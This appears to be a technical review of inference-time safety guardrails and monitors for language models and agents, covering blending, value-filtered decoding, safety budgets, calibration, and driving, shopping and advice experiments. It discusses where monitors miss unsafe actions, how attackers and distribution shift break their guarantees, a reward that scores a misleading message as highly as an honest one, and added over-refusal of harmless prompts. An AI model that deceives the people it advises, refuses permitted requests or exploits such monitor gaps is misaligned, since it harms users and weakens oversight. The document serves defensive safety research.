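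A very low probability from the small model acts almost as a veto when logits are added, but not when probabilities are averaged. Suppose the specialist gives a harmful opening 98% and a refusal 2%, while the small model gives them 0.1% and 99.9%. With equal weights, averaging the probabilities leaves the harmful opening at 49%, while averaging the logits reduces it to 18%.

ALIGNBEAM also chooses only from tokens on the small model's list, so even with α = 0 its output isn't quite the specialist's own. In ReGuard's formula, by contrast, β = 0 recovers the base model exactly.

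The system blends only the beginning of the answer, usually the first six tokens, and then the specialist continues alone. By default it generates three candidate answers this way, and a small language model acting as a judge picks the least harmful. Across five specialist and general models, the average refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 38.1% to 91.5%. On WildJailbreak, which uses longer and more elaborate attacks, the average rose by only 1.5 points to 21%, and the finance model's rate fell by 9.5 points.

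The blending accounts for only part of the gain. When Chawla and colleagues replaced the small model with a version that had no safety training, Llama-3.1-8B still refused about 25% to 52% of harmful prompts. The safety-trained version added about 25 percentage points. Its excessive caution also carried over to Llama, whose refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look suspicious, rose from 11.0% to 22.3%. The default setting takes about five times as long as ordinary generation, and a version with one candidate and no judge takes about twice as long.

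Blending only the opening tokens works because a refusal usually starts in the first few words. For Llama-3.1-8B, blending the first three tokens raised refusals on AdvBench from 30.4% to 92.7%. A mathematics model, however, began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer anyway, so blending had to cover its first 20 tokens. Advice to a driver has no such cut-off, because the phrase that makes it sound urgent can come at the end.

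Safety Q-values would be harder to translate this way than probabilities. If the base model has a single token for "urgently" and the guardrail splits it into "urgent" and "ly", the Q-value of "urgent" reflects the safest continuation, which may not be "ly". To score "urgently", the guardrail would have to process "urgent" and then compute the Q-value of "ly", which takes an extra pass for each word that splits. Han and colleagues' value network avoids the mismatch because it scores pieces of text instead of vocabulary entries.

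*Token-level Ensembling of Models with Different Vocabularies* (2025) instead searches over combinations of tokens from both vocabularies. At each step, a model may add one token or none, so the models can split the same text differently. Llama 3's vocabulary and a second one of 32,000 tokens form about 4 billion pairs, so the search can't score them all. Neither this method nor ALIGNBEAM uses values that measure distance to a failure, so blending a ReGuard-style guardrail with a model from another family would need its own test.

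## Stepping in only when the value is low

Blending changes the base model's probabilities wherever the safety values of tokens differ. In the three-word example, it cut the probability of "Please" from 71% to 18% even when all three words were safe by a wide margin. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) call it an unnecessary intervention when steering alters a text that the base model would have finished safely. A safety value doesn't measure style, accuracy or helpfulness, so each of these changes can make the text worse without making it safer. The alternative is to leave the base model's probabilities unchanged until a value falls below a threshold.

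### ReGuard's switching rule

As a safety filter, ReGuard computes the Q-value of each action the task policy proposes. If the value is above 0, the system carries out the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy chooses the action.

If the base model in the driving task answers "B" (straight on) and the Q-value of "B" is −0.1, the guardrail replaces "B" with the allowed letter that has the highest Q-value. At the next step, the base model proposes an action again. Pandya and colleagues call this filter "least-restrictive" because, if the Q-values were exact, it would override only actions that make a later failure unavoidable.

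The advice task combines switching with blending. Here the guardrail checks the manoeuvre the driver intends to make, and it stays silent unless the Q-value is below a small threshold ε. When it does speak, it writes the message with the blending formula. The switch therefore decides whether the driver gets any advice, and blending decides how the advice is worded. (Even so, the guardrail spoke up at more than 60% of the steps in these tests.)

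A threshold slightly above zero compensates for some of the errors described earlier. In the earlier example of a slight failure, discounting leaves at most nine steps of warning, and an ε of 0.05 would extend this to 14. The higher threshold also helps compensate for ReGuard's tendency to overestimate its ability to recover. However, it interrupts drivers who are in no danger more often.

This rule accepts or replaces a whole action. That works for a steering command, but an answer of several hundred words may go wrong at only one word.

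### Filtering one token at a time

Einbinder and colleagues apply the threshold to each token. Their value V is the probability that the text will turn out safe if the base model writes the rest, so it is a base-policy value between 0 and 1. Their method, value-filtered decoding, drops every token whose value is below a threshold c and rescales the others:

P_c(a) = P(a) / Z if V(s + a) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

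Here s + a is the text with token a added, and Z is the total probability of the tokens that pass. We can apply the same rule to the invented Q-values of the three-word example, with c at 0:

| | "Please" | "Steer" | "Urgent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| Q-values of −0.05, 0 and 0.05: blending | 18% | 43% | 39% |
| Q-values of −0.05, 0 and 0.05: filter | 0% | 88% | 12% |
| Q-values of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55: blending | 18% | 43% | 39% |
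| Q-values of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55: filter | 71% | 26% | 4% |

The filter removes "Please" when it is dangerous and does nothing when all three words are safe. It keeps the base model's proportions among the words that pass, so "Steer" remains about seven times as likely as "Urgent".

Einbinder and colleagues prove that the filtered distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base model of any distribution that avoids all tokens below c. At a single step, though, blending can gain more safety with less divergence. With the lower Q-values, blending has a KL divergence of 0.92 and an average safety value of 0.011, while the filter has 1.22 and 0.006. Blending has to do better here because it is the exact solution to the trade-off between average value and KL divergence. The filter's advantage is that it leaves the base model unchanged at steps where no token falls below c.

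In practice, the system draws a token from the base model and accepts it if its value is at least c, so it doesn't have to compute values for the whole vocabulary. If the token fails, the system draws 39 more and takes the first that passes. If none passes, it uses the candidate with the highest value. If the only safe token has a probability of 1%, 40 draws miss it about two times in three, and the system uses an unsafe token instead.

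### Why filtering cannot lower expected safety

If the values are exact, filtered text is at least as likely to be safe as the base model's. The value of an unfinished text is the average value of its possible next tokens, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.70. A threshold of 0.3 removes the third token and raises the average to 0.77. Removing the lowest values can never reduce an average, so filtering the choice of one token and letting the base model write the rest is at least as safe as using the base model alone. Einbinder and colleagues extend this to the whole text by working backwards from the last token.

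They also show that any unfinished text the filter allows will end safely with probability at least c if filtering continues. The proof assumes that at least one token always passes the filter. With exact values, this assumption could fail only at the first token, because any text with a value of at least c has some next token whose value is also at least c.

A higher threshold is not always safer. In the earlier example of the driver who follows only urgent advice, the openings "Careful" and "Steer left" are equally likely. Without steering, "Careful" ends safely 40% of the time and "Steer left" 5% of the time. A threshold of 0.3 removes "Steer left" and lowers the failure rate from 77.5% to 60%. A threshold of 0.04 keeps both openings but removes every continuation of "Steer left" except the urgent phrase, which lowers the failure rate to 30%.

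Best-effort values would do better in this example. With c at 0, a filter using them would drop "Careful", keep "Steer left" and then require the urgent phrase, which would bring the failure rate to zero. Blending with the same values and a weight of 5 left the rate at 13.7%.

### How often the filter disturbs a safe text

A text's value can dip and then recover. An answer that starts by describing how burglars open locks may end as advice on which lock to buy, and a strict filter would have changed it halfway through. Einbinder and colleagues limit how often this happens. Among the texts that the base model would have finished safely, the share whose value ever drops below c is at most

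c / (1 − c) × mean of (1 − p) / p

where p is the probability that the base model answers a given prompt safely. If p is 0.9 for every prompt and c is 0.3, the bound is 0.429 × 0.111, or about 4.8%. Raising c to 0.5 raises it to 11.1%.

As the text grows, the proof tracks the probability of the text so far among texts that end unsafely, divided by its probability among texts that end safely. This ratio starts at 1 and is never negative. For texts that end safely, its expected next value always equals its current value, so Ville's inequality limits its chance of ever reaching 21 to 1 in 21. For V to fall from 0.9 to 0.3, the odds of an unsafe ending must rise from 1:9 to 7:3, a factor of 21, which requires the ratio to reach 21. A text that ends safely therefore has at most a 1/21, or 4.8%, chance of such a fall.

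The mean in the formula covers only prompts that led to safe texts, and prompts with a high p produce more safe texts. Once we weight the prompts accordingly, the mean simplifies to (1 − P)/P, where P is the base model's overall share of safe texts. With a threshold of 0.3, the bound is 8.2% for a model that is safe 84% of the time, but 100%, and therefore uninformative, for a model that is safe only 30% of the time.

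The bound doesn't apply to ReGuard's values because they don't form a fair game. A fair game requires each value to be the average of the next values under the base model, but a best-effort value is a maximum instead.

### Calibration when the value is an estimate

A real system has only an estimate of V, so the formula no longer applies. Einbinder and colleagues replace it with conformal calibration, a way of setting a threshold from a sample of past cases:

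1. Let the base model answer a set of held-out prompts, and keep the answers that are safe.
2. For each one, record the lowest estimated value at any point in the text. The filter would have changed this answer only if c were higher than that number.
3. Choose a target rate α, and set c as high as possible while disturbing no more than about a share α of these answers.

One dataset had about 860 safe answers. With α at 5%, the formula allows 42 of them to fall below the threshold, one fewer than 5% of 861 rounded down. With this small correction, the probability that the filter will disturb a new safe answer is at most 5%, and this guarantee holds exactly for a finite sample.

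The calibration guarantee covers only false alarms, and it holds however inaccurate the value estimates are. If a network assigned values at random, calibration would still keep unnecessary interventions at or below 5%, but the filter would catch few unsafe texts. The proof that filtering cannot lower expected safety requires exact values, so it still doesn't apply to estimated values after calibration.

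### Results on three safety datasets

Einbinder and colleagues used Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma 4 E4B as base models. They took prompts from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, three public datasets for training and testing harmless assistants. They estimated V with a small network that takes the base model's hidden states as input. To train it, they sampled 16 to 24 answers to each of 5,000 prompts and used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to label each answer safe or unsafe.

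On HH-RLHF, where the base model was safe 84% of the time, the results depended heavily on the target rate:

| Target rate α | Safe answers | Helpful answers | Answers left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% |

The rate of unnecessary interventions closely followed the target. At the strictest target, α = 5%, the filter changed about 17% of all answers, and at most about 4% of all answers were safe ones that it disturbed. It must therefore have changed most of the unsafe answers, but the share of safe answers didn't measurably rise. A low threshold removes only the worst tokens, and the text that follows can still be harmful. Raising the share of safe answers to 93.5% required letting the filter disturb up to 45% of the answers that were already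 safe. Results on BeaverTails were similar, with safe answers rising from 86% to 92.5% at α = 65%.

The filter can also turn a safe answer into an unsafe one. In one example, the base model declined when asked about Molotov cocktails and suggested legal hobbies. The filtered model picked a different word partway through the refusal and then described what a Molotov cocktail is made of.

Einbinder and colleagues compared the filter with three other methods that used the same value estimates. Controlled Decoding uses the blending described earlier. ARGS adds a weighted value to each likely token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. CARDS accepts or rejects candidate tokens at random, with a higher chance of accepting those with higher values. All three methods changed every answer. At a given level of safety, the filter's answers stayed much closer to the base model's.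 The filter balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as the other methods or better, except on PKU-SafeRLHF, where it had no advantage.

The helpfulness score counts complying with a harmful request as helpful and refusing as unhelpful, so part of the drop in helpfulness from 50% to 42% is what a safety method should produce. The same model labelled the training data and judged the final answers, so the value network could have learned the judge's mistakes. The researchers checked 280 answers and agreed with the judge on 91.4% of them.

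### What happens when the values are wrong

Einbinder and colleagues calculate how far errors in the values can distort the blended probabilities. Suppose every value may be wrong by up to η. They measure the damage by total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any group of tokens. For blending with weight λ (the β of ReGuard's formula at T = 1), they prove that this distance is at most

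tanh(λη / 2)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is close to its input for small numbers and levels off at 1 for large ones. With ReGuard's weight of 38 and an error of 0.05, the bound is tanh(0.95), or about 0.74. At worst, a group of tokens that should have a probability of 13% ends up with 87%.

The filter's output changes only if an error moves a token across the threshold. The three-word example shows how much depends on where the values lie. With errors of up to 0.05, the worst possible shifts are:

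| True Q-values | Blending, weight 38 | Filter, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05, 0, 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 | 0.73 | 0 |

In the lower row, every word is far above the threshold, so the error doesn't change which words the filter allows. In the upper row, all three words lie within 0.05 of the threshold, and the filter is more sensitive to the error than blending is. If the network rates "Please" 0.05 too high and the other two 0.05 too low, "Please" and "Urgent" land exactly on the threshold and pass, while "Steer" falls below it and is removed. The probability of "Please" rises from 0% to 95%. A guardrail for driving would face values like those in the upper row when it matters, close to the last point at which the car can still turn.

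Einbinder and colleagues tested the effect of errors in the value estimates by adding random noise to them. The filter gave safe answers more often than Controlled Decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it scored 93.5% without noise and 87.5% with the most noise, while Controlled Decoding scored 79.5% in both cases. This is good evidence that the filter was safer at the chosen settings, but only weak evidence that it tolerates errors better. Controlled Decoding used a blending weight of only 0.2, so it changed the base model's output very little and noise could not affect it much. By the formula above, even an error of 1, the largest possible for a probability, could shift the output by at most 0.1.

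### A safety budget for the whole answer

A single threshold treats each token separately, though harm can also build up over an answer. InferenceGuard, which Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, introduced, gives each answer a safety budget and subtracts a cost whenever the text becomes more harmful. Without discounting, the update is simply

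budget left = previous budget − cost of the new token

Suppose an answer starts with a budget of 10, and its first three sentences have costs of 3, 0 and 4. That leaves 3, so a fourth sentence with a cost of 4 would exceed the budget. Because costs are never negative, later good behaviour can't restore the budget. The remaining budget is therefore always at its lowest at the end of the answer, and it behaves like a safety margin that never grows.

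Watching the budget alone would have the same weakness as a guardrail that checks only one step ahead. Ji and colleagues found that adding the budget to methods that choose one token at a time didn't help, because the budget had no effect until it ran out, and by then the method couldn't undo the tokens it had already chosen. InferenceGuard therefore searches over several partial answers, called beams. The search resembles blockwise Controlled Decoding but keeps the best few continuations in each round instead of only one.

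For each continuation, a small network called the critic uses the language model's internal state and the remaining budget to predict whether the finished answer will stay within the budget and how helpful it will be. If the predicted chance of staying within the budget is above 50%, the continuation's score depends only on predicted helpfulness. Otherwise, the continuation gets a large penalty. When every continuation fails this test, the system samples again and excludes the tokens that appeared at the same positions in the failed ones. The critic is trained on answers that the base model wrote without steering, so its predictions are values for the base policy.

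The title uses "almost surely safe" in the sense of probability theory, meaning safe with probability one. If overspending carries an infinite cost, any policy with a nonzero probability of overspending has an infinite expected cost. An optimal policy with a finite expected cost therefore overspends with probability zero.

That theorem requires that a policy within the budget exists, that the system finds the optimal one, and that the language model's internal state contains everything needed to determine future costs. "Safe" means only that the total cost assigned by the cost model stays within the budget. InferenceGuard itself uses a large finite penalty, a learned critic and a limited search. With a penalty of 1,000, a one in 10,000 chance of exceeding the budget adds 0.1 to the expected cost, which a more helpful answer could outweigh.

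The experiments confirm that the system can fall short of the theoretical guarantee. Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on PKU-SafeRLHF with a budget of 10. With Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training, all answers stayed within the budget. With Alpaca-7B, which had none, 91.04% did, so about one answer in eleven broke a constraint that, in theory, an optimal policy would almost never break. These were still the highest safety rates of any method they tested. ARGS also produced safe answers, but mostly by keeping them very short. The same cost model defined the budget and measured the results, so a harm it fails to recognise would count as safe in both.

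Control barrier functions, a standard tool for safety filters in robotics, use a more gradual rule that lets the safety margin shrink by at most a fixed fraction per step. If the fraction is 20%, a margin of 1 may fall to 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.51, but never to zero. The filter begins to restrain the system well before failure and tightens as the margin shrinks. Pandya and colleagues list CBF-LLM, which Miyaoka and Inoue proposed in 2024, among the control-inspired methods for steering text towards safer regions. The rule guarantees safety only if some allowed action can always satisfy it. An engineer can sometimes prove this for a car from its equations of motion, but a text classifier's score comes with no such proof.

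### What a check can guarantee for a learned value

ReGuard has no formal guarantee. Pandya and colleagues say that one can be derived after training with techniques such as conformal prediction, and they cite work that does this for learned controllers, but they didn't do it themselves.

A driving guardrail could be calibrated on failures instead of safe runs. We would sample many situations, let the recovery policy take over in each, and collect 999 cases in which the car still crashed. We would then sort the Q-values recorded at the moment of takeover from lowest to highest. If the threshold ε is set to the 950th value, the guardrail would miss at most 5% of new crashes of the same kind on average. This method bounds missed failures, whereas Einbinder and colleagues' calibration bounds false alarms. If the value network is poor, ε will be so high that the guardrail intervenes almost all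 the time.

Such a guarantee holds only on average over cases. A 5% miss rate could mean 1% in nine tenths of situations and 41% in the remaining tenth, and the calibration would not show which situations are in that tenth. An operator who cares about narrow roads or night driving would have to calibrate on those separately.

The 5% guarantee also requires new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, which roughly means that they come from the same source and that their order carries no information. Different users, a new version of the base model or a higher sampling temperature can all break this condition. An attacker who searches for prompts that the value network misjudges can also break it. Ji and colleagues similarly leave jailbreaks to future work, saying they still have to analyse whether their guarantees hold there. Once the condition fails, the true rate could be 6%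 or 60%, and restoring the guarantee requires collecting new cases and calibrating again.

The threshold can also change the conditions. A guardrail that steps in earlier takes over in different situations from those in the calibration set, so it has to be checked on the situations that the final threshold produces. If the crashes all come from the advice simulator, the 5% applies only to its simulated driver, not to people who react differently to a warning.

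## What the driving, shopping and advice experiments found

Pandya and colleagues tested ReGuard on three simulated tasks, only one of which used blending:

| Task | What ReGuard outputs | Blending |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | One letter, for right, straight or left | No |
| Shopping | The number of the page element to click | No |
| Advice to a driver | A message of up to 50 tokens | Yes, with β = 38 and T = 1 |

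The driving and shopping results are therefore evidence about the learned safety values, not about blending them with a base model's logits.

### Driving

A driving run succeeds if the car reaches the far end of the track without hitting an obstacle or leaving the road. In this test ReGuard chose every steering command itself. The researchers compared it with eight other controllers.

Privileged is the small network that receives the car's exact position and heading. It was trained with the same reach-avoid equation as ReGuard and is treated as an upper bound. Two more controllers, called Myopic, start from the same Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct model as ReGuard, but a language model acting as a judge rewards each answer separately. For Myopic-Privileged, the judge's prompt contains the Privileged controller's answer, so it only has to check for a match. For Myopic-Realistic, the judge is given the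 situation and has to decide whether the action will keep the car safe and let it reach the goal. The other five controllers are general-purpose models with no training on the task.

The last two columns of the table show how each controller performed as a monitor, giving the share of safe proposed actions it approved and the share of unsafe ones it flagged. An action counts as safe if the controller's own recovery policy could still save the car afterwards.

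| Controller | Success | Failure | Safe actions approved | Unsafe actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged | 85.2% | 13.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Myopic-Privileged | 81.9% | 16.2% | – | – |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% | 99% | 56% |
| Myopic-Realistic | 44.4% | 55.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5 (minimal thinking) | 39.5% | 59.4% | 2% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.4% | 70.2% | 25% | 74% |
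| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 22.8% | 76.8% | 95% | 5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct | 22.3% | 72.5% | 52% | 58% |

The most informative comparison is between the two Myopic controllers, which share a base model and a training algorithm and differ only in whether the judge's prompt includes the right answer. Without it, the judge's feedback was so poor that success fell from 81.9% to 44.4%. Rewarding one answer at a time evidently works if the reward already accounts for what happens later, but the judge couldn't predict that from the description. ReGuard reached 77.3% without a judge, using only margins measured in the simulator.

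Myopic-Privileged also did 4.6 points better than ReGuard while reading the same text. A one-billion-parameter model can therefore drive better from these descriptions than ReGuard does, so most of ReGuard's gap to the Privileged controller probably comes from its training rather than the text input.

The comparison with GPT-5 and the other general models is less informative. The prompt required a single-letter answer, and GPT-5 ran with minimal thinking, so the models had little opportunity to reason about the turning circle. ReGuard had also trained for 400,000 iterations on the track, whose two obstacles stay in fixed positions, while the general models were new to it. The researchers report no test on a layout that was also new to ReGuard.

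### Why the monitor overrates its ability to recover

ReGuard's true negative rate of 0.56 means that it approved 44% of the actions after which its own recovery policy failed to save the car. The general models' monitors were worse overall. A monitor that guesses at random has two rates that add up to about 100%, and so did most of these models: GPT-5 flagged almost everything and Llama-3.1-70B almost nothing. ReGuard's two rates add up to 155%. (GPT-4o's reported rates would make it wrong about nearly every action in both directions. Reversing its answers would then give an almost perfect monitor, so there may be an error in those figures.)

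The low rate seems odd because ReGuard had an F1 score of 0.99 when the researchers checked whether each monitor agreed with the Privileged controller about which situations are still recoverable. The metric doesn't seem to inflate this score. GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini all scored exactly 0.29, and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0. If the metric measures how well a monitor finds unsafe situations, and about 17% of situations are unsafe, a model would score 0.29 by always answering "unsafe" and 0 by always answering "safe". On that reading, ReGuard identifies almost the same unrecoverable situations as the Privileged controller.

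The two results are consistent because they use different standards. The F1 score is based on whether the best available driver could still save the car, and the true negative rate is based on whether ReGuard could. ReGuard learns a best-effort value, so it approves an action whenever a good enough driver could recover, but its own driving isn't always good enough.

The overall failure rates give a rough estimate of the size of this effect. ReGuard failed in 18.8% of runs and the Privileged controller in 13.2%. If the Privileged controller fails only from starting positions where ReGuard also fails, a monitor that perfectly predicted the Privileged controller's failures would flag only 70% of the starting positions from which ReGuard fails. A monitor using exact best-effort values would therefore still miss many failures when the recovery policy is imperfect.

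This matters more when the agent proposes unsafe actions more often. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed actions are unsafe. ReGuard would approve 891 of the 900 safe actions and 44 of the unsafe ones, so about 5% of its approvals would be mistakes. If 500 were unsafe, it would approve 495 safe actions and 220 unsafe ones, and 31% of its approvals would be mistakes. A monitor could avoid the mismatch by learning the value of the recovery policy as it actually behaves, as Cao and colleagues' SARSA update does for the policy that generated the training texts.

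### Shielding other models

In the next test, ReGuard worked as a safety filter for three Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters. Each model drove, and ReGuard replaced its answer only when the Q-value fell to zero or below. ReGuard protected all three models without being retrained.

The researchers trained their equivalent of Llama Guard on 200,000 examples to predict failure one step ahead, and compared their method with it. When this monitor raises an alarm, the run stops. They also tested the monitor with each of the two Myopic controllers as its recovery policy.

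ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models, but the Llama Guard equivalent had the lowest failure rate. Pandya and colleagues explain that the Llama Guard equivalent can "cheat" by stopping the simulation before a crash. Suppose an unprotected model reaches the goal in 25 runs out of 100 and crashes in the other 75. A monitor that halts 70 of those 75 runs one step before impact lowers the failure rate to 5%, but still only 25 runs reach the goal. On a real road, the 70 halted cars would have crashed. In the experiment, too, the Llama Guard equivalent's success rate was no higher than that of the unprotected models.

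Halting is a reasonable fallback in some other settings. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026), the available actions include HALT, which hands control to a person and ends the run safely from any state that isn't already unsafe. For an agent that edits files or sends emails, a low failure rate achieved by halting would be a real safety gain, though the task would remain unfinished.

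Myopic-Privileged reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove all the time, but it did not substantially raise the success rate as a fallback for the next-step monitor, the Llama Guard equivalent. The monitor handed over control too late. This result gives experimental support to the general argument in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) that guardrails that assess each step separately may detect an unsafe outcome only once the system is committed to it.

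Pandya and colleagues attribute ReGuard's advantage to training the monitor and the recovery policy together. Their comparison shows that the monitor has to look ahead, but it doesn't show that joint training is necessary. Testing that would require pairing ReGuard's monitor with Myopic-Privileged as the fallback. This combination might even do better than ReGuard, since Myopic-Privileged drives better.

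The test also used weak drivers. Llama-3.1-70B, which is much larger than any of the three protected models, succeeded in only 22.8% of runs on its own. A weak driver crashes often and has few successful runs for ReGuard to disrupt, so the experiment can't show how often ReGuard would interfere with a competent driver.

### Shopping

The shopping assistant has to bring a cart under a $50 budget before checkout and can remove at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with 7 of 8 starting carts:

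| Model | Carts within budget |
|---|---|
| ReGuard | 7 of 8 |
| GPT-4o | 7 of 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5 of 8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 5 of 8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 4 of 8 |

One cart contained seven items totaling $469.89, priced from $14.47 to $209.99. Removing five items left two, and only 4 of the 21 possible pairs cost less than $50. ReGuard and GPT-4o both kept items priced at $23.95 and $16.99, for a total of $40.94. Llama-3.1-8B kept a $101.99 item, for a total of $118.98.

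Keeping only the two cheapest items would have brought the total to $31.46, which is $18.54 under budget. With exact safety values, ReGuard would have scored that cart higher than the one it produced, which was only $9.06 under budget because ReGuard removed the cheapest item. The result still counts as a success because the test measures only whether the total is under budget.

Eight carts are too few to rank the models. A 95% confidence interval for 7 successes out of 8 runs from 47% to nearly 100%. ReGuard beat the model it was fine-tuned from by only two carts. Even if ReGuard handled the same five carts as its base model and two more, two equally good models would differ on those two carts in ReGuard's favour one time in four. The tie with GPT-4o is equally uncertain, but it suggests that a capable general model can manage this kind of budget without special training. That makes sense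 because the task mostly requires comparing prices, and a few lines of ordinary code with a table of prices would solve it exactly.

### Advice to a simulated driver

In the advice task, the correct manoeuvre in the assistant's prompt comes from the Privileged controller, so the test measures persuasive wording much more than the choice of a safe action. Both ReGuard and the unmodified Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave advice at every step:

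| Driver | Adviser | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unmodified model | 82.4% | 16.6% |
| Ordinary | ReGuard | 84.9% | 15.1% |
| Heeds only urgent advice | Unmodified model | 42.9% | 56.7% |
| Heeds only urgent advice | ReGuard | 53.3% | 46.5% |

The Privileged controller succeeded in 85.2% of its own runs, so a driver who always followed its answers should do about equally well. With the ordinary driver, the unmodified model was already within 3 points of that rate, which left little room for improvement. With the driver who heeds only urgent advice, it was 42 points below, and ReGuard closed about a quarter of that gap.

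Pandya and colleagues report neither the number of driving runs nor error bars, so it is hard to say how reliable these differences are. If the runs are independent, it would take roughly 1,700 runs with each adviser to distinguish a gain of 2.5 points from chance, and about 180 for a gain of 10.4 points. The larger gain, for the driver who needs urgency, is therefore more convincing.

The assistant's prompt also stated that this driver listens only to urgent advice. The unmodified model had both the correct manoeuvre and the way to present it, yet more than half of its runs failed. The example message in the driver's prompt is "This is very urgent. Steer right." There are only three manoeuvres to recommend, so three fixed messages of this kind might have beaten both models, but the experiment did not test them. A comparison with them would show whether learned safety values are useful for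 this task.

The training also doesn't reward honesty. When the advice doesn't sound urgent, the driver is told to follow a fixed rule: go straight if advised to go right, turn left if advised to go straight, and turn right if advised to go left. An assistant could therefore get the car to turn left by calmly advising the driver to go straight. The safety margin depends only on where the car ends up, so this misleading message would get the same value as an honest one. Both sample messages in the paper name the manoeuvre that the driver then makes, but the researchers didn't measure how often this happened.

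In a further test ReGuard spoke up only when the driver's intended manoeuvre had a low Q-value. The comparison was with the same driver receiving no advice:

| Driver | Guardrail | Success | Failure | Steps with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 44.9% | 54.7% | – |
| Ordinary | ReGuard | 64.2% | 25.4% | 62.1% |
| Heeds only urgent advice | None | 26.4% | 67.8% | – |
| Heeds only urgent advice | ReGuard | 41.6% | 57.1% | 72.4% |

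These gains look larger than those from advice at every step, but the comparison favours ReGuard because its prompt included the correct manoeuvre, which the driver alone was not given. Some of the improvement must come from that information. Isolating the effect of the safety training would require the unmodified model to give advice at the same steps with the same answer in its prompt.

For the ordinary driver, the failure rate fell by 29.3 points while the success rate rose by 19.3. The remaining 10 points are runs in which the car neither crashed nor reached the goal. The researchers don't explain these runs, but the car may have circled until time ran out.

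The shield gave no advice at 38% of the steps, which also led to more failures. The ordinary driver failed in 25.4% of runs with the shield, compared with 15.1% when ReGuard advised at every step. If the monitor had reliably identified the last moment when advice could help, the two rates should have been closer. A monitor that overestimates the car's chance of recovering would produce this pattern, because it would sometimes withhold advice until it was too late to prevent a failure.

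### What remains untested, and related work from 2026

The advice experiment compares only two blending weights. ReGuard used β = 38, and the unmodified model is equivalent to β = 0, assuming it also sampled at T = 1. Pandya and colleagues report no results for other weights or temperatures, so we can't tell whether a weight of 10 would have worked as well or a weight of 60 better. They also report no measure of fluency. No real person took part as a driver or shopper. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, but the newest model they tested was GPT-5, from 2025.

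Nobody appears to have replicated ReGuard yet. Several 2026 papers test related guardrails, and their results are relevant to how well ReGuard's might generalize to more capable agents.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, studied what happens when an accurate monitor interrupts an agent. An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed, or it can spoil one that would have succeeded. If p is the agent's failure rate, r the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues and d the share of successful runs that it spoils, the success rate changes by

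p · r − (1 − p) · d

The monitor, a small language model, rated a failing run as riskier than a successful one about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's context. On a question-answering benchmark, these interventions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38.5% or less. On a household simulation where Qwen-3-8B succeeded in only 5.8% of tasks, they raised the rate to 8.6%.

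We can apply the formula to ReGuard's shield for the ordinary driver. The driver failed to reach the goal in 55.1% of runs, and the shield raised the success rate by 19.3 points. Pandya and colleagues don't report how many otherwise successful runs the shield spoiled. If it spoiled 5% of them, it must have rescued about 39% of the failing ones. At these rates, the shield would help only drivers who fail more than about 11% of the time, and it would lower the success rate of a driver who fails 5% of the time by about 3 points. One advantage of ReGuard over the interventions that Vasudev and colleagues tested is that it supplies a recovery action instead of leaving the agent to find one.

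*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini-3.7-Flash. Its guardrails prompt a language model to predict an action's consequences, whereas ReGuard learns to predict them from measured outcomes. The strictest version blocks an action if its predicted consequences are bad and asks the agent for another.

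In digital office tasks, this version improved the safety score of all four models tested. GPT-5.6-Terra's rose from 72.5 to 78.3 out of 100, though its task completion score fell from 89.8 to 85.2. In simulated household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both safe and successful rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini-3.7-Flash but fell for the other three models. Token use was about six times as high in the office tasks and three times as high in the household ones. The forecasts also became less reliable further into the future, where they matter most for this kind of guardrail.

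Training the forecaster may help. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trained one model both to predict how an agent's run will continue and to judge whether the run is safe. It reports that average protection on four benchmarks was 15.9 points higher than with other guardrails, and that the agents' completion rate on harmless tasks was 5.1 points higher. This agrees with the driving results, where the trained ReGuard was a far better monitor than any of the prompted models.

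Zhao and colleagues also ran a control that is missing from the ReGuard experiments. They corrupted the forecasts before the agent saw them, and some of the safety gains remained. Part of the benefit must therefore have come from something other than the forecasts' content, such as the extra chance to reconsider. Researchers could run a similar control for the advice task by shuffling the safety Q-values among the plausible tokens before blending and checking whether the driver still does better.

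## What steering costs in fluency, coherence and helpfulness

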